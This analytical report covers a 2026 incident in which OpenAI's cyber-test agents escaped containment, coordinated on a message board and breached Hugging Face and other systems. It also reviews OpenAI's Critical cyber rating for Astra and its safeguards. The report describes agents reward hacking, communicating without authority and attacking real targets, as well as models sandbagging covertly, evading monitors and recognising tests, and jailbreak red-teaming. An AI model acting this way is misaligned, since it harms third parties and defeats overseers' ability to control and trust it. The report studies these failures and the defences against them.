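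The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July, and investigators found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the response hadn't understood that the agents were communicating or why that mattered.

The agents were back online on 8 July and had a new message board the same day. METR reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, the attackers used login credentials that people had exposed publicly and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They went from running commands on one machine to high-level control across several clusters of machines in under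 13 hours.

| Who was affected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents ran commands on dozens of production servers, took credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. |
| Hugging Face users | Agents used accounts whose credentials were already public and copied some private datasets. |
| A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company | Agents took over the customer's application and launched further attacks from it. They didn't compromise Modal's own platform. |
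| A user of an unnamed storage service | Agents used the account to store stolen credentials and attack material. OpenAI found no wider effect on the service. |
| OpenAI | Agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or products. |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site and had reported the attack to law enforcement. Three days later, OpenAI received its decisive alert, which concerned the agents' continuing attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI connected the two cases on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, judged the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited,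 and noted that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

Hugging Face concluded that autonomous attacks make a broad, patient campaign cheaper, and that defenders need AI to keep pace. When it tried to analyse the attack records with commercial models, their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. It added that this wasn't an argument against safeguards.

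OpenAI's August reports blame four patterns in the models' behaviour:

- reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the tester didn't intend
- persistence on tasks that seemed impossible
- unauthorised communication
- a readiness to adopt other agents' goals

The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, and agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. Harder tasks and larger budgets, which are usual ways to avoid underestimating a model, therefore helped to cause the escape. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some earlier cheating, and that it wasn't monitoring the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, during these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging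 Face.

The reports differ somewhat on why the models broke in. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first disclosure that they did it to get the test's solutions, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. METR's explanation seems more convincing, because by then the agents could already produce the flags. It is also more worrying in one respect, because a developer can't easily control what a model believes about the scoring, even if it keeps the answers away from the model.

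METR's inquiry was narrow, though. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from what it noted. The inquiry didn't cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's response, so the public account of the missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI.

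### What changed in testing

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. It later locked away the research model and also paused some training. It now requires untrusted code from models to run inside stronger sandboxes with separate network controls around them, so that defeating one barrier shouldn't be enough to get out. High-risk tests are not allowed to access the internet, even indirectly, except for stored pages needed for specific work.

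OpenAI now expects the staff on call to pause a test if its new monitoring raises a severe alert and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when staff let a suspicious run continue. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken.

Organisations other than OpenAI have had problems too. Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real targets in AISI's tests that summer. It didn't need to escape, because the testers had allowed internet access. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of cases, across all the major AI companies, in which agents acted against the clear intentions of developers or users. METR wants companies to log such cases and investigate the worst ones in depth.

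Sealed tests, now Anthropic's default, are safer but may understate a model's ability. The agents that attacked Hugging Face relied on credentials they had found online, and a model in a sealed network can't search for them there. Testers can plant credentials, but then they are deciding in advance what the model will find.

### Do scores predict real attacks?

The Hugging Face incident is the best public evidence that cyber tests measure real abilities. Hugging Face was a working company with its own defenders, and nobody had prepared a route for the models to find. OpenAI concluded that the abilities measured in tests such as AISI's carry over to real systems. Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that benchmarks and expert assessments had already given reason to expect leading models to be capable of this kind of attack. Barry adds in *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging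 Face incident* that the attack required no jump beyond the known abilities of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a point in favour of the tests, but Barry made it after the event. A forecast of which models could breach which kinds of company, published beforehand, would be much stronger evidence.

The attack on Hugging Face also differed from what the tests measure. ExploitGym scores one agent working alone, whereas the attack involved hundreds of agents that divided the work and shared what they found. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent reproduced an exploit that the research model had already used, and ran commands on a Hugging Face server. In AISI's later tests on the Zero Energy range, Sol failed every time. A single agent's score won't show whether a model that can't complete an attack alone may still be dangerous in a group.

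One successful attack can't establish a success rate either. OpenAI mentions that the agents also tried various attacks that failed, but calculating a rate would require a full count of attempts and targets. Hugging Face was also an unusual target because it processes files that strangers upload, which it describes as a point where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed". A bank or a water utility would have different weaknesses.

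Researchers often can't use records of criminal attacks to compare a model's test scores with what it did, because investigators can't tell which model the attacker used. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to study and still didn't know which model was involved until OpenAI came forward.

The most useful missing evidence would come from attacks on the live networks of consenting organisations, with their usual defenders on duty. Testers could run models with low, medium and high scores against the same networks and record how often each one got in, how far it went and how soon someone noticed. After July 2026, they would also need a convincing way to keep the models inside the networks they had permission to attack.

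## How was it decided that models had crossed the cyber thresholds?

OpenAI's leaders decide whether a model is High or Critical in cybersecurity by weighing automated tests, expert assessments and the reliability of both. No score automatically puts a model in either category. In 2025 they judged every model to be below High, but by September 2026 they had rated one Critical.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's position |
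|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Below High, with 27% on a capture-the-flag test |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High, with 76% on the same test |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High |
| February 2026 | The first model in the High group | Treated as High |
| By August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Critical cannot be ruled out |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical |
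| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Treated as High |

The jump from 27% to 76% changed how OpenAI prepared for its next models, although it didn't make GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a High model. In December 2025, the company told Axios that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" High. GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model released that month, stayed below the threshold. On 23 January 2026, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would reach High "soon", according to CISO Marketplace's *OpenAI signals imminent cybersecurity high threshold as GPT-5.2-Codex transforms defensive security* (2026). The first model OpenAI treated as High followed in February.

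About six months later, OpenAI tested Astra for a few days and concluded on the night of 6 August that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. It announced this the next day. It also told the White House, a step that an official described as voluntary in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

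### Ratings as a precaution

OpenAI's wording differs from one step to the next. When it "treats" a model as High, it accepts the obligations that come with the rating without claiming to have proved that the model is that capable. "Cannot rule out" describes the limits of the evidence. On 1 September, OpenAI went further and wrote that it believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Some news reports did not preserve these distinctions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, although OpenAI said that day only that it might.

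The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to act before it has proof that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross one, and it calls for "extreme caution" with models that are only forecast to reach Critical. This makes sense because rating a model too low may give attackers a tool that can cause a catastrophe, while rating it too high delays a product and frustrates some customers. Tests also provide only a lower bound on ability, so a company that insisted on proof would have to wait until the model had demonstrated the dangerous ability.

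Astra's High rating in biology is an example of a precaution. In the system card, OpenAI reports that the model exceeded the indicative threshold on three of the four tests for High, and that two of the four may be saturated. On one of the three, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, short of the 80% threshold, but OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. OpenAI rated Astra High but noted that laboratory studies might eventually change that conclusion.

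Outsiders learn less from precautionary ratings. A customer or regulator who sees a model rated High can't tell whether the model has shown the ability or whether OpenAI has run out of tests that could show it lacks the ability. The safeguards are the same in both cases, so this is a problem mainly for people who use the ratings to follow the progress of AI.

Ratings below a threshold have a different weakness, because a model might be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, but caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably. The test shows that Astra can sandbag covertly when told to, but it isn't evidence that Astra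 does so by choice. The result makes it harder to trust a finding that some future model is safely below Critical. It doesn't cast doubt on the Critical finding, because a model can't fake a working exploit.

### The evidence on Astra

By the time OpenAI assessed Astra, it had retired its internal capture-the-flag test and another benchmark it had used to judge whether models had reached the High threshold, because both were saturated. It replaced them with four public benchmarks and two of its own. It also had its own experts run the model against real software and commissioned outside tests from Irregular.

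#### ExploitBench

ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed it. It can earn up to 16 points for progress towards running code of its own choosing, and it gets all 16 if any of its five attempts fully succeeds. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried.

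That is good evidence that Astra can turn known flaws into exploits, but weaker evidence that it can do so reliably. If a model succeeded in 60% of independent attempts on each flaw, it would still have about a two-in-three chance of a perfect score. V8 is also only one part of a browser, and the rest has further defences.

The biggest concern is contamination, the possibility that a model has already seen the answers in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then succeeded by using a different published flaw it recalled from memory. OpenAI acknowledged that contamination may have inflated the results.

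#### A fresh set of flaws

OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public after the end of Astra's training data. Astra managed to run code of its own choosing on these far more often than Sol did, and with far fewer output tokens. (These results reflect the wider permissions that OpenAI gives vetted defenders, which ordinary users don't have.)

The new set shows that memory explains only part of Astra's advantage. Astra also found two zero-days during the test and used them in an exploit, which OpenAI hadn't asked for. Since the Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws, the two discoveries are arguably more relevant to the rating than how often Astra exploited the known ones.

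#### Other automated tests

The remaining benchmarks cover skills that ExploitBench leaves out. SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find flaws in browser software as well as exploit them. SRE-Bench tests whether it can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Given four attempts at each problem, Astra solved 99.2% of SRE-Bench and Sol solved 68.7%. Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens as Sol, so an attacker using Astra could attempt much more on the same budget.

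Sandbox Bench is the most relevant to OpenAI's own security. It has 22 challenges based on the kinds of software the company uses to contain its models, and all but one of the flaws are zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 and Sol on one. OpenAI points out that its real systems have several more layers of protection. Even so, the result supports the part of the threat model in which a model gets past its developer's controls.

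OpenAI also tested Astra on an updated version of ExploitGym, the benchmark it was using when its models attacked Hugging Face. This version runs entirely offline, and a second AI model checks that each exploit used the intended flaw. Astra outperformed Sol on this version too.

#### Expert-led assessments

The expert-led assessments came closest to what the Critical threshold describes. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. The targets included a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both hardened. Company experts watched for safety problems and checked the results, but OpenAI barred them from offering ideas or steering the research.

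After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then realised that the copy they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack. It succeeded after another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

These rules largely address the worry that the experts' own skill might explain a success. The experts did step in once, by noticing the difference between the two copies of the browser, but that was hardly a hint about how to attack it. A harder problem is that OpenAI did this work itself and withheld the products' names, with good reason, since many users may not yet have a patch. As a result, hardly anyone except the company and the products' maintainers can judge how well protected the targets were.

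#### Irregular's tests

Irregular's results are more mixed. In its tests on real software and hardware, Astra found and exploited zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One of the flaws would let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used database system. But none of its successful attacks was on a fully hardened target.

On its own, that would make a Critical rating doubtful, since the threshold requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The two sets of results may differ because of effort. OpenAI's experts let Astra work on the browser for a total of 41 hours with web access, whereas Irregular tested it without public internet access. OpenAI and Irregular may also have had different standards for calling something hardened.

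Later evidence favours OpenAI's judgement. On 1 December, EconoTimes reported that GPT-6 Astra had 11 successful runs on AISI's Zero Energy range. This result comes closer to meeting the other Critical condition, which concerns novel attacks on hardened targets, but it is inconclusive because nobody was defending the network.

### How much the wording leaves open

A careful reader could have put Astra on either side of the Critical threshold. The framework doesn't specify how many systems are "many", which protections make a system "hardened", or which systems are "critical". OpenAI's summary of the threshold on 1 September was looser than the original. It replaced "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step" and left out the requirement for exploits "of all severity levels", although the full text appeared further down the page.

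OpenAI's system card gives an indicative threshold for every current biology test but none for the cyber tests. On a set of virology questions, for example, the threshold is 31%, roughly the score of a strong human expert, and Astra scored 56%. An outsider can see that Astra did much better than Sol on the cyber tests but can't tell what score would have kept Astra at High.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had raised a similar complaint in 2025. It expressed doubts about the High capability threshold and also called the standard for High safeguards "super vague", because it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough. People can therefore dispute both when an obligation begins and what would satisfy it.

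The vagueness probably did little harm in Astra's case, because OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation. But a company that wanted to avoid a Critical rating could have cited Irregular's results and defended a rating of High using the same text. Greater precision also has drawbacks, because a fixed list of targets would go out of date and a developer might train its models to do badly on it. OpenAI could still reduce the vagueness by stating before each assessment how many targets it will use, what protections they must have and how many successes would count as Critical.

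### Did OpenAI halt development?

A Critical rating is supposed to have immediate consequences. Version 2 of the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The company also expected to update the framework before any of its models got that far. What happened was more gradual:

- **July:** After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the work case by case. It also began its two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which covered some of Astra's training.
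- **7 August:** It announced a pause in any work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. Work that did meet them could continue.
- **18 August:** OpenAI reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold and that a significant number of other Astra jobs remained paused. Smaller training runs went on.
- **28 August:** It restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra.
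- **1 September:** It rated Astra Critical and announced that the safeguards were good enough for release.
- **3 September:** It released Astra.

OpenAI therefore never stopped developing Astra completely. Whether it broke its own rule depends on how one reads the rule.

In OpenAI's favour, the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI was already introducing stricter controls when it announced on 7 August that Astra might be Critical. It stopped the work that didn't comply, and by the time it made the formal finding, it had judged the safeguards sufficient. Axios described the August slowdown as required by the framework.

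On the other hand, pausing only the riskier work is a generous interpretation of "halt further development." If the possibility that Astra was Critical justified stricter controls on 7 August, it arguably also justified a full halt, at least until OpenAI could show that those controls met a Critical standard. Nobody outside the company could check whether they did, because OpenAI had never published such a standard. The company also restarted its largest run four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

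The two-week pause may have been mostly a response to a security failure, which would make it weaker evidence that OpenAI complied with its framework. Fortune called it the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety, and mentioned the framework's commitment in the same report. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but two weeks later it wrote that it had paused after the Hugging Face incident to harden its training systems. Astra's possible rating led to the selective restrictions of 7 August and the stricter requirements that followed.

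OpenAI probably complied with the halt clause, largely because the clause requires so little. The company decides for itself what a Critical standard is and whether its safeguards meet it, and a halt has no minimum length, so it would be difficult to break the clause without openly ignoring it.

OpenAI more clearly failed to meet its expectation of a new framework. An expectation is weaker than a promise, but this one mattered because a company's wish to release a dangerous model can't influence rules written before it has the model. OpenAI instead worked out what Critical safeguards should be in the same few weeks that it was preparing Astra for release.

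### The release and its critics

OpenAI justifies releasing Astra by saying that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk from both malicious users and the model itself. These safeguards include stronger refusals, more monitoring and tighter limits on advanced cyber work. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal Safeguards Report, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The system card summarizes that report but omits details that might help attackers.

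The framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if its safeguards are good enough both during development and at release. OpenAI also argues that defenders should have such models before attackers do. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters in August that the company felt an urgent need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios.

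That argument is a reason to get Astra to defenders quickly, but a weaker reason to offer it to the public, since OpenAI had a separate programme for vetted defenders. The case for a general release depends more on how well the safeguards work. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety overview that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to.

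Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), published the day after the August statement, criticised the companies for slowing down without stopping. They had all settled on the milder word "pacing". Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might make a pause like OpenAI's necessary. This claim was surprisingly confident, given that Anthropic had already disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests.

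Neither company stopped, as Axios correctly noted, but OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The delay to Astra is harder to measure because OpenAI hadn't announced a release date. The release came 27 days after the first public warning, which isn't long to install new safeguards, test them and look for ways around them, though some of that work had started in July.

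According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. The team was responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, including cyber risks. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists. If the report was accurate, OpenAI disbanded the team only weeks before making its most serious cyber rating to that point.

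### Later models and the missing new framework

OpenAI rated only part of the GPT-6 family Critical. On 22 September, it released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and treated both as High. It gave them the safeguards it had designed for the GPT-5.6 generation instead of the newer ones for Astra. Safeguards therefore depend on each model's rating, even among models that OpenAI trained in similar ways and sells under the same name.

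GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. In the cyber section of its system card, OpenAI lists tests that inform the assessment of Critical capability but has no separate group for High, while the biology section has both. OpenAI seems to treat it as settled that its strongest models reach High. GPT-6.2 Astra did even better than GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, so a rating below Critical would be hard to defend.

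OpenAI also makes models specifically for security work. It announced GPT-5.6-Cyber in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), three days after its first warning about Astra, and later introduced GPT-6 Cyber. The framework ordinarily exempts a model from extra safety measures if OpenAI adapted it from one rated below High, so the exemption can't cover a specialised version of a High or Critical model. Such a version should have at least the same cyber rating as the original, because the extra training is meant to make it more useful for security work.

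OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework to cover training and deployment together and to reflect what future models can do. It also planned to involve outside organisations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, addresses some of the same topics, including how the company contains models during research, tests and monitors them in-house, and protects against misuse after release. But version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, still appears to be current, and the GPT-6.2 system card uses its three categories and its High and Critical levels.

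## Which safeguards does the category call for, and how are they tested?

A model with strong hacking skills could cause severe harm if a malicious person used it, if it acted without anyone's permission, or if someone stole it. OpenAI plans its cyber safeguards mainly around misuse and unauthorized action, and covers theft with security controls. Its Preparedness Framework calls for a way to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and a minimum level that the safeguard must reach.

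The table lists the main protections with the claims they must support and some of the tests OpenAI suggests. The framework states no claim about theft, so that entry is an inference.

| Route to harm | Protection | Claim | Possible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Refusal training | Users can't get dangerous help, even with jailbreaks. | Attacks by experts and AI systems, measured by success for a given effort; jailbreak bounties |
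| Malicious user | Classifiers and account enforcement | The developer stops misuse before it reaches an unacceptable scale. | Share of misuse caught; time taken to fix a known jailbreak; number of accounts testers can open undetected |
| Malicious user | Trusted access | The people who get the capability won't cause severe harm with it. | Gradual release to more users, with checks for abuse |
| Model acting without authority | Alignment training | The model follows instructions and avoids harm in unfamiliar settings. | Situations that tempt it to misbehave; records of real use |
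| Model acting without authority | Isolation | The model has no means of doing the damage. | Attacks on the barriers, or on simpler versions of them |
| Model acting without authority | Monitoring | Oversight detects harmful actions and prevents them. | Agents that misbehave on purpose, to see whether the monitors catch them |
| Theft | Security of the model's weights | Neither outsiders nor insiders can take a copy. | Independent audits and simulated attacks |

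### Malicious users

For Astra, OpenAI considered three catastrophes in particular: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and a breach of international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. OpenAI assesses whole campaigns as well as single requests.

The first layer of protection is the model's own training. OpenAI trained Astra in simulated computer environments, some modelled on real use, so that it learns to act safely as well as give safe answers. OpenAI also trained Astra to support a stricter setting, which the company applies to accounts it considers higher risk. In that setting, Astra refuses most of the dual-use work it would normally do.

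Classifiers are the second layer. A fast one checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity or biology. If it does, a slower model that can reason about OpenAI's policy classifies the kind of help the answer gives and blocks the most dangerous kinds. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs classifiers on the model's internal activity as it writes. These can pause an answer partway through while a separate check assesses whether it is harmful. OpenAI also blocks users without trusted access from some work that can be legitimate, such as large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities.

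In the third layer, OpenAI reviews accounts whose behaviour passes a set level of risk, automatically and sometimes by hand. It can then tighten the blocking, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or ban the account. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the company's other users. This layer can catch patterns that don't show in any single conversation, but often only after some harm has been done.

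#### What the refusal figures measure

OpenAI tested the first layer alone with a fixed set of jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests (95% confidence interval 88.4–94.4%), and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% (53.9–64.1%). The intervals are far apart, so chance doesn't explain the difference. Of the cheaper models released later in September, GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% and GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5%, although Luna may score well partly because it refuses more requests of every kind.

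The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI had AI attackers write the prompts to defeat its earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training Astra, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Cyber was still Astra's weakest area in the test, which also covered biology and violence.

An 8.5% failure rate would be alarming if refusal were the only protection, because an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but persistence does help, so OpenAI has a second test in which an AI attacker adapts over several turns. The model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a given budget. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

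Neither test includes the classifiers that protect the public product. How much protection these add depends on whether they fail on the same requests as the model. If the classifiers miss one harmful request in ten, the two layers together would let through less than 1% of the test prompts if their mistakes are unrelated, but the figure could be as high as 8.5% if they fail on the same prompts. In biology, OpenAI trains the two layers separately for this reason.

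OpenAI also attacked the model and its safeguards together. It checked whether a jailbroken Astra could still build exploits on ExploitBench, since a jailbreak matters less if it leaves the model unable to build them. Neither previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on known attacks produced a successful exploit. But a search for new methods found jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

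One part of this automated testing used about 200,000 hours on A100-class chips, or roughly 23 years on a single chip. The testers could also see Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies, which real attackers can't. This was a serious effort, but OpenAI doesn't report how many jailbreaks it found or how much work each one took. It expects that some jailbreaks will work across many kinds of request on any model of this type. The practical aim is therefore to make them hard to find, and the most useful figure to publish would be the effort needed to find one.

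#### Outside testers and bounties

Four private companies also looked for jailbreaks in Astra before its release. OpenAI let them see which layer had blocked each request, so they could probe for weak points more systematically than an ordinary user. They found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria, which require a jailbreak to unlock prohibited help and leave the model capable enough to be useful. They may have found less serious ones. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI chose the testers and wrote the criteria.

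Government testers are more independent. Anthropic gave the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of its classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The two agencies found a range of vulnerabilities, some of them after Anthropic released the models, so its own testing had evidently not been enough.

Bounties extend the search to anyone who wants to try. Anthropic pays outside researchers through HackerOne for reporting flaws in its classifiers and its own security. A bounty can run for as long as a model is on sale and attract people the company would never have thought to hire. A month with few reports is hard to interpret, though, because the company may not know how many people tried, and someone who finds a valuable jailbreak may choose not to report it.

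### A model that acts without authority

OpenAI relies mainly on alignment training to keep a model from attacking anyone on its own initiative. Monitoring is the backup, and OpenAI hopes future models will never trigger it.

The most relevant test recreates part of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added a honeypot, tempting nearby infrastructure that the model could attack instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, tried to attack it in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In an updated version three weeks later, Sol tried in 59.6% of cases and succeeded in 53.0%. Astra again made no attempts, and neither did the two cheaper GPT-6 models.

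Another test gave the models a message board that appeared to be used by other agents. When Sol found the board, it tried to communicate in 84% of runs and carried out an unauthorised action in 52%. Astra tried to communicate in 27% and took no unauthorised action. OpenAI also simulated how Astra would have handled more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

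These are large improvements on behaviour that caused real harm in July. OpenAI wrote some of the tests with that incident in mind, so the results are better evidence against a repeat than against a different incident. Astra may also have recognised that some of the tests were tests. In a similar simulation, its written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.8% of tasks, compared with 0.75% in the original records of staff use. OpenAI warns that seeing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable.

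Isolation limits what a misaligned model could reach. The strict security rules that OpenAI introduced for Astra in August also apply to all of OpenAI's other cyber-related work. A new Astra model must pass alignment tests before OpenAI's staff can use it. OpenAI then restricts its use for a period before making it widely available as a coding agent.

OpenAI monitors all internal use of Astra with tools, and most customer use of Astra with tools. The monitoring system checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data or deleting files without permission. Inside OpenAI, the system alerts staff who can stop the work. In customers' conversations, it can stop the work automatically, and some users can then review what happened and resume.

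The monitor runs alongside the model and doesn't approve each action in advance, so some harm can happen before it intervenes. Coverage varies between products, and in some cases the monitor can send an alert but can't pause the model.

The larger problem is that the monitor depends on reasoning that Astra can partly control. In one experiment, OpenAI gave models instructions for writing their reasoning, such as using a certain format or avoiding a certain subject. At comparable lengths, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. Astra could also sometimes evade the internal monitors on request, so monitoring alone wouldn't justify the release. The case for release depends more on the alignment results, which come from tests that Astra may sometimes recognise.

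### Theft of the model

Anyone who stole Astra's weights could run the model without classifiers, account checks or monitoring, and could probably train it to stop refusing. Every other safeguard therefore depends on keeping the weights secure.

OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra and limits who can reach them. It also restricts outgoing network traffic, watches for attempts to copy the weights out, and has a programme for detecting threats from insiders. Its framework requires these further measures for High models:

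- staff get only the access that their jobs require
- more than one person approves changes to critical infrastructure
- a security team is on call at all hours
- independent auditors check the controls regularly

The public has less evidence about protections against theft than about any of the other safeguards. The system card lists Astra's security controls but reports no tests of how well they would stop a thief. Some of that secrecy is justified because details could help an attacker, but an independent auditor could publish an overall verdict without revealing them.

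### Trusted access

Safeguards strict enough to stop most attackers also stop defenders. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models block most cyber work. Both Anthropic and OpenAI therefore give vetted users models with fewer restrictions. The company then has to establish whether the person making a dangerous request is trustworthy, rather than whether the model would refuse it.

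#### OpenAI's Daybreak

Daybreak has had two levels since August 2026. Daybreak Blue offers OpenAI's general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, such as finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI trained specifically for security research, including developing exploits.

Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build an exploit that demonstrates a flaw with ordinary access, and 92% with Blue. For simulated attacks on a customer's systems, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. With Blue, Astra also completed every request to find, analyse or patch vulnerabilities.

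Blue unlocks very little of the most dangerous work. Astra with Blue fully completed only 3.5% of OpenAI's separate set of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits into one attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, completed 95.0%. An earlier Red model completed only 57.3%, and security researchers complained about its refusals. Removing the classifiers wasn't enough for this work because Sol itself still refused, so OpenAI trained a different model.

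Individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak if they do authorised security work. OpenAI checks their identity, requires legal declarations, restricts what they may do and monitors their use. Since September, individual members have had to protect their accounts with hardware security keys, because a criminal who took over a trusted account would get its privileges. OpenAI is adding restrictions on high-risk organisations and countries.

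OpenAI was more cautious with Astra. It first gave the model's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of organisations, which it declined to name to Fortune (2026). It planned to add those abilities to Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the safeguards. In November it introduced GPT‑6 Cyber, a specialised model trained to stay within the limits that a researcher sets (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). Only authorised security researchers can use it (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber*). OpenAI also lets partner security companies use its restricted models on behalf of some customers.

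#### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing. The group included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic is giving companies … access to its unreleased Claude Mythos model*. The programme grew from about 50 organisations in April 2026 to roughly 200. By then, its members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Tolomia (2026) in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*.

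Anthropic said at the time of the expansion that a general release would need safeguards that it had not yet built and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had built either. In August, it let business customers use Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans their code and suggests patches (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

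A separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, had already given vetted users fewer restrictions on less capable models. On 6 October, Anthropic added Mythos models to the program and divided it into three tiers. The table summarises the conditions in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers and independent researchers | Security-testing firms and organisations' own red teams (staff who attack systems to test them) | Organisations with authority to test critical systems, such as power grids or interbank transfers |
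| What it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, and checking whether a vulnerability is real | Authorised attacks on systems, and the development of exploits and other offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, and research into the most severe techniques |
| Maximum number of users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
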